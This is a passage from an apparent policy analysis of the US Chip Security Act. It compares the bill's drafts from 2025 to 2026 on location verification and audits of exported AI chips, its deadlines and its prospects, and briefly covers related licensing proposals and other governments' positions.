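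The main weakness is that companies may not believe the promise. Export policy can reverse within months, as it did over the H20, while a tamper-proof chip could take years to develop. A chipmaker would probably discount a promise that a later administration could withdraw, and would want the promise written into a contract or law before assigning engineers to the work. The government would also need its own testers to attack the features, because a company that earns market access by installing them has little reason to make them stronger than the definition requires.

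## What governments have asked for in law

By early December 2026 no government appears to have made a chip governance mechanism compulsory, and only location verification was close to becoming so. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan asked officials to explore location verification. The request did not bind chipmakers, but members of Congress could cite it as an endorsement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who said the Chip Security Act would carry out the plan "by implementing location verification". Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the act in the House, added that the administration had given technical assistance with it.

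The act changed considerably between its first draft in May 2025 and the version that Huizenga offered in June 2026.

### May 2025: location checks within 180 days

AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, is an unofficial copy of the original House bill. The bill would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The verification had to use techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so the bill would have required only what engineers could already do.

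The bill defined a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure and gave no examples. An audit might have counted as a physical measure, but chips had to be "outfitted with" the mechanism, a phrase that does not naturally describe an inspection. Within the same 180 days, Commerce would also have had to require licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

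Commerce had one year to study the harder mechanisms, which would prevent tampering, verify workloads and alter how illicitly acquired chips function. For each method, officials would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and what an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale.

If the Secretary judged any of these methods appropriate, Commerce would have had to require it within two years of finishing the study. A chipmaker could therefore have faced a second mandatory mechanism within three years of enactment, possibly one that changed how smuggled chips worked.

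### August 2025: one year, and audits count

The sponsors soon loosened the bill. *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from the U.S. House of Representatives dated 15 July, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It removed workload verification and the altering of smuggled chips from the study. Commerce would develop incentives, such as faster export licences, for further mechanisms instead of developing requirements, as the original bill had directed.

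Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, put similar terms into a discussion draft for that year's defence bill. It listed four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- certificates from an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
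- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence

Audits and certificates don't depend on any feature of the chip. An American cloud company with servers in Malaysia could have complied by keeping good records and following secure procedures, while an independent Malaysian operator would probably have needed an audit or a signal check. Inspectors already know how to count servers, so the list also made the one-year deadline much easier to meet.

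The August draft kept the duty to adopt any improvements the study identified, but gave Commerce two years to do the study and two more to impose the results. The draft was visibly unfinished, since the report on the study was due a year before the study itself, and the text still contained a drafter's question about the record that exporters would have to keep.

To deal with foreign competition, the draft also let Commerce apply American export controls to comparable chips made abroad, under the foreign direct product rule. If that did not solve the problem, Commerce could waive the act's requirements. Without such a provision, American chips would have had to meet a requirement that a Chinese competitor's chips did not.

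### March 2026: the committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, but accounts of the vote differ. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which produces no tally. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) confirms only that the committee approved the bill with amendments. The 42 to 0 count is probably right. Committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded one later the same day, which could explain the discrepancy.

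The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for on-chip mechanisms than it looks. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to vote for the bill, said the bill would require chipmakers to implement "technical security measures", and Huizenga's office described it in almost the same way. But the committee's text let Commerce accept on-site audits, so a member could have voted for the bill while opposing any new function in a chip.

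The committee also dropped the requirement that a mechanism establish where the chip is. Its text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), instead requires "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". This suits timed replies, which can rule out China far more easily than they can identify the building a chip is in.

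Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for periodic rather than random audits. An owner who knows the date can prepare the site, as the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests. Commerce could solve this without a change to the bill by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations.

### June 2026: a study before the rule

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June, added an assessment before the first requirement. Commerce would have to start it on the day of enactment. The assessment would identify possible mechanisms, analyse their costs, develop incentives for companies to adopt them and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. The first requirement would have to be consistent with those recommendations.

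The drafts compare as follows:

| | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, with a report after 210 days |
| What it must establish | Location | Location | Whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Methods that count | None listed | Audits, certificates from American companies, timed replies, others | The same, plus combinations and statements from other entities that Commerce considers reliable |
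| Sent for study | Tamper prevention, workload verification, altering smuggled chips | Tamper prevention and other methods | Costs and incentives before the first rule; tamper prevention and other methods after it |
| Adopting the study's results | Compulsory if Commerce judges them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional |
| New hardware for location checks | No exclusion | Excludes "hardware-based" checks | Excludes checks that need physical changes |

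The June draft is weaker than the committee's March text in two places. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", and the June draft replaced that phrase with the link to Commerce's recommendations. The March text also required Commerce to make someone report when a mechanism could not rule out diversion. The June draft changed "includes" to "may include", so Commerce could leave that duty out. Without a duty to report failures, a location check would depend on the owner's honesty, as Fleet Intelligence does now.

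Other parts of the June draft are stronger. When an approved company states that it controls its chips, the statement would have to cover repair and disposal as well as operation, which would close an obvious route for chips to leave a data centre as scrap. Commerce could keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, and could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply information for it. The May 2025 bill also allowed a register, but only licence holders had to supply the information. The register is still optional, which Rehman considers a mistake because the records could later help verify a treaty.

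The requirements would apply only to data-centre chips outside the United States. Commerce could vary the methods by region and company. It could also waive the act if the act placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would first have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

Huizenga wrote his June draft as an amendment to the House's version of the annual defence bill. The House passed that bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, whose summary of the technology provisions does not include chip security. The Senate had failed on 14 July, by 50 to 46, to begin debating its own version, for reasons unrelated to chips.

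By mid-November the act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The other two would restrict sales of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final package. Eastland reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

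When Eastland reported on the act, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Her sources expected publication within days and described the changes to the three bills as minimal. Her description of the act fits the June draft's acceptance of inventories, but she doesn't say which version the negotiators started from. The June draft's deadlines are therefore the best available guide to the final ones, which may differ.

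The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so enactment is likely. If it failed, the act would lapse when a new Congress convened in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

If the June deadlines survived and the bill became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to meet this timetable:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
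| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| First requirement and final rule | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

### What the deadlines reward

The drafts from May 2025 to June 2026 all limited the first requirement to techniques feasible on the day of enactment. A location check that engineers had shown to work by then could be included in the first rule. A sealed enclosure that passed its tests six months later would have to wait for the study of stronger mechanisms, which Commerce might not act on until the end of 2030.

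The June draft doesn't define "feasible", so Commerce would have to decide whether small demonstrations on the H100 are enough or whether the law requires evidence from many data centres. The trade associations' complaint that location checks are untested could then become a legal argument against a rule requiring them.

The deadlines are realistic for software. IAPS estimated that implementing a location check would take six months, almost exactly the 180 days in the first draft, and Avellar and Grunewald estimated about a year, which matches the later drafts. Deadlines like these would be unrealistic for a FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne expect to take at least two years even if engineers add it to existing chips.

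The longer deadline does not show that the technology was less ready than the sponsors first thought, because Commerce could have met the original 180 days more easily once audits counted. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the extension, and Huizenga acknowledged that the bill had benefited from industry feedback.

Under the June draft, administrative steps would take up most of the year. Commerce would have 60 days after its report to propose a rule, then 95 days to consider comments and finish it. A polished location check would not speed this up unless Commerce chose to act before its deadlines. The check would be more useful as evidence. If the trial suggested earlier, at several hundred sites, finished by early summer 2027, officials would have its results while they were deciding what to recommend. Without a trial, Commerce would probably prefer audits, which it already understands.

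The act gives companies much less reason to prepare anything that needs new hardware. Its sponsors wrote that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". The August 2025 wording excluded any "hardware-based" check, which could have ruled out even existing designs because they rely on a secret key inside the chip. The June wording avoids that problem but still leaves out better physical protection for the key.

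Commerce would have to study tamper prevention, repeat the study each year for three years and support related research. The June draft provides no money for this work. A chipmaker deciding whether to spend millions on a tamper-resistant design would see a possible requirement four years away that the Secretary could drop.

The draft also does not make the market promise that CNAS proposed. Commerce would have to recommend any export control changes that could give more flexibility to buyers whose chips have security mechanisms, but nobody would have to adopt the recommendations.

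### Foster's licensing proposal

Foster's planned bill for 2027 would go beyond location checks by requiring advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting, so a chip could not do useful work without one. He does not appear to have published the text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether chips inside the United States would need them.

The Chip Security Act could not easily serve as the legal basis for a check that stops unlicensed chips from connecting, because its sponsors excluded mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality. Foster would need separate legal authority. The 42 to 0 vote for the act doesn't show that his colleagues would grant it, since many of them may have supported the act partly because it excluded kill switches.

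The deadline for licensing would largely determine the kind of mechanism used. If Foster reused the wording about techniques feasible at enactment and allowed one year, Commerce could probably require only a firmware check on existing chips. Licences that could withstand a hostile state would need new hardware, so the deadline would have to be several years away.

Preparation before 2027 could therefore affect the bill's contents. If an independent team attacked a firmware licence check on an H100, it could tell Congress how much protection to expect from a mechanism built to a short deadline. Without that test, legislators would have to choose between a quick mechanism of unknown strength and a strong one that nobody has finished.

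The politics may become more favourable. Democrats will take the Senate majority in January 2027, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has called for Congress to act on chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But support for export controls doesn't necessarily extend to licences built into chips.

### A rule on use with no mechanism behind it

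Commerce already has a rule that a location check could not enforce, because it depends on who uses the chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. Kasanmascheff adds that an operator can also need a licence to start supplying such a company from chips it already has.

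Investigators would have to rely on contracts, payment records and the operator's own account of who uses its machines. Metering would help only partly, because a record of how much a chip computed does not identify the customer. The rule goes further in regulating how chips are used than any version of the Chip Security Act, and Commerce issued it without waiting for a technical way to check compliance.

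### Other governments

No law in the UK, the EU, Singapore, Malaysia or China appears to require AI chips to carry a governance mechanism. The EU comes closest to needing one, because some duties in the AI Act depend on how much computation a model took to train, but the act does not require chipmakers to build a meter that could confirm developers' figures. The British government has paid for research through ARIA but does not require anyone to use the results.

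Singapore and Malaysia matter mainly because the American law would apply there. The Chip Security Act covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a reseller in Johor could fall under it when selling servers to a neighbour. The June draft would also require Commerce to explain how its rule works in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. A register of every chip's location and user could conflict with those laws, and such a country might more readily accept a local audit than signed replies sent to American servers.

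China has moved in the opposite direction. Its internet regulator treated the American proposals as a reason to question Nvidia about the H20. Beijing could still require similar functions in chips from Huawei, over which the Chip Security Act gives Washington little control. Under the June draft, Commerce would have to assess every year how competitive foreign chips had become, and a large enough supply of chips without such functions could help justify waiving the American requirement.
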